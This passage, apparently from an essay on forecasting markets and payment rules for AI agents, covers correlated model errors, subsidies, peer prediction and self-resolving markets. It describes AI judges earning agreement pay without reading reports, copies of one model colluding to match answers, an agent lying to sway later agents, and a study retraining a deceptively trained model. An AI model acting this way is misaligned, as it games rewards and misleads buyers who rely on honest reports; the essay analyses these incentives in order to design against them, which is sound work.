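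A company can divide evidence among its own agents. An exchange can't do this for independent traders, but it could encourage them to use different search services. In ForecastGym, about four in five of the web addresses were returned by one of the four services and not by the other three. Changing the service altered Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst models. Much of the 0.043 difference came from one poor service, so a source isn't worth adding just because it returns different results.

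Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro added at most 0.6 points to the better model's score. Shifting weight towards a model trained specifically for forecasting added about 2.7 points. They chose the best mixtures using the same questions they scored them on, so both gains are probably too high.

**Weights that allow for correlation.** Suppose two copies of one model have errors with a correlation of 0.9, and a third, equally accurate model makes independent errors. Equal weights give the two copies two thirds of the influence. The weights that minimize the variance of the combined error give the copies 51% in total, and that variance is about 9% lower than with equal weights.

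Estimating such weights is hard because fifteen models have 105 pairwise correlations, and new versions may replace the models before enough questions settle to estimate them. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains that choosing which models to include is also hard, because a model's value depends on the others in the group. There are 15,504 ways to choose five models from 20. When data are scarce, a simpler rule is to treat all copies of a model as one forecaster.

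**Limits on each owner.** In the election-market example from Smart and colleagues' model, a limit that cut the rich trader's share of the money from 30% to 10% would reduce the price error from three cents to one. The limit must apply to each owner rather than each account, because otherwise the trader could avoid it by opening three accounts. It would also restrain a rich trader who was right when everyone else was wrong, and it would not limit the combined influence of a thousand separate customers using the same AI model.

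**Subsidies for corrections.** Suppose a contract in a market that uses a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) trades at 60 cents when the right price is 40, and finding this out costs a trader $10. Correcting the price earns an expected $0.081 × b, where b is the liquidity parameter set by the operator, so b must be at least about 123 to cover the research. If the market opened at 50 cents, the operator then risks losing up to $85. If ten copies of one model all do the research, only the first to trade earns the reward. If the copies share a mistake, the prospect of that reward leads them to move the price the wrong way.

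Statistical corrections can't substitute for better-informed traders. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets about whether their creators would achieve personal goals. The final prices overstated success by 4.4 percentage points, but a correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. The prices' main weakness was that they didn't separate successes from failures well. The creators knew more about their own goals, and their orders accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for creators of markets about outside events.

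**Payments that resist coalitions.** Agents can still gain from some joint lies under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule. In the earlier rain example, the rule also raised the buyer's maximum bill for honest forecasts from 2.38 to 5.04, including the fixed fees. A buyer who knows who owns the agents could instead buy one forecast from each owner. Each owner would then have no other reports to coordinate with their own, but the buyer would no longer see how much that owner's agents disagreed.

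### When nobody learns the answer

Some questions never settle. For example, a company might pay AI judges to rate reports whose true ratings will never be revealed. It could pay the judges for agreeing with each other, but this can reward them for not reading the reports.

Suppose half the reports are good, and each judge independently rates a report correctly 80% of the time. Two honest judges will agree on 68% of reports, so if agreement pays each judge $1, each earns 68 cents per report on average. If both answer "good" without reading anything, each earns $1 per report.

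Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead pays a judge for helping to predict another judge's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate language model, called the expert, to estimate the probability of the other judge's answer before and after seeing the first judge's. The payment is

log P(other judge's answer, given this judge's answer) − log P(other judge's answer)

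| Judges' behaviour | Pay for agreement | Peer-prediction pay |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reports and answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Always say "good", and the expert knows it | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always say "good", but the expert expects honest judges | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Run on one model and always match, with 80% accuracy | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Once the expert expects the empty answer, that answer gets no reward, because an answer that everyone always gives doesn't help predict anything. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Their proof assumes that the judges and the expert agree on how answers are related, and that the expert also gets a higher reward for accurate predictions. As the third row shows, an expert that never updates its expectations could still reward an empty answer.

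Older versions of peer prediction give weaker protection. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in the original method, uninformative answers can pay at least as well as honest ones. It also describes a failed attempt to elicit honest grades, in which graders had no reason to report what they had observed because their payment did not depend on it.

Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even with an expert about one sixtieth of the model's size. By contrast, ordinary LLM judges did worse than guessing when they assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. These results show that peer prediction can favour honest answers over deceptive ones, which is a different problem from a whole group settling on an uninformative answer.

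Peer prediction can't separate shared knowledge from shared bias. In the last row of the table, two copies of one model earn ten times as much as equally accurate independent judges. If all judges favour long reports, that bias helps to predict their ratings, so they earn money for it. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) warns that LLM evaluators can be especially biased when they share a design or training data with the model they evaluate. Pairing judges that run on different models would help but would not remove a bias they all have.

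### Markets that settle on their own forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its last forecast in place of the missing answer:

1. Agents report a probability one at a time, and each sees all earlier reports.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. Most agents earn money for moving the forecast closer to the final one, and lose money for moving it away.
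4. The last few agents receive a flat fee, because too little new information arrived after their reports.

The final agent has seen every earlier report, so its forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. An agent that repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. Unlike paying agents to agree, this design doesn't reward a group for giving the same uninformative answer.

An agent could still try to mislead the agents that follow it. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50% and the first agent's evidence supports 49%. If that agent claims 99%, and the next agent knows almost nothing and believes the claim, the final forecast stays near 99%. In an LMSR version with b = 100, the first agent earns about $64 by lying, compared with about two cents for reporting honestly.

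Independent evidence from later agents reduces the lie's influence. If each agent has a signal that is right 70% of the time, the researchers' upper limit on that influence falls by about 8% with each agent. Reducing the limit to a tenth of its starting value takes 27 agents, all of whom would receive the flat fee.

The researchers prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when agents start with the same beliefs and their signals are independent given the true answer. Copies of one model violate the second condition. Suppose the first agent misreads a merger contract and moves the forecast from 50% to 20%, and every later agent makes the same mistake. The first agent earns about $19. If it had instead read the contract correctly and reported 60%, it would have lost about $14 when the others moved the forecast to 20%. An ordinary market pays according to the actual outcome, so it would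 eventually reward the agent that read the contract correctly.

There is little evidence on how self-resolving markets work in practice, and Srinivasan and colleagues call testing them the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market that predicted whether scientific studies would replicate and was right 75% of the time. The organisers paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the actual results to determine their pay, so the market's accuracy is not evidence of how well self-resolving markets work.

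More simply, a buyer could have trusted experts rate a random 5% of the reports and pay the AI judges by a proper scoring rule on those reports alone. If the judges can't tell which reports the experts will rate, each does best by answering honestly on every report, whatever the other judges do. The buyer has to pay for the experts' time, and the judges' earnings will vary more because they depend on fewer reports.
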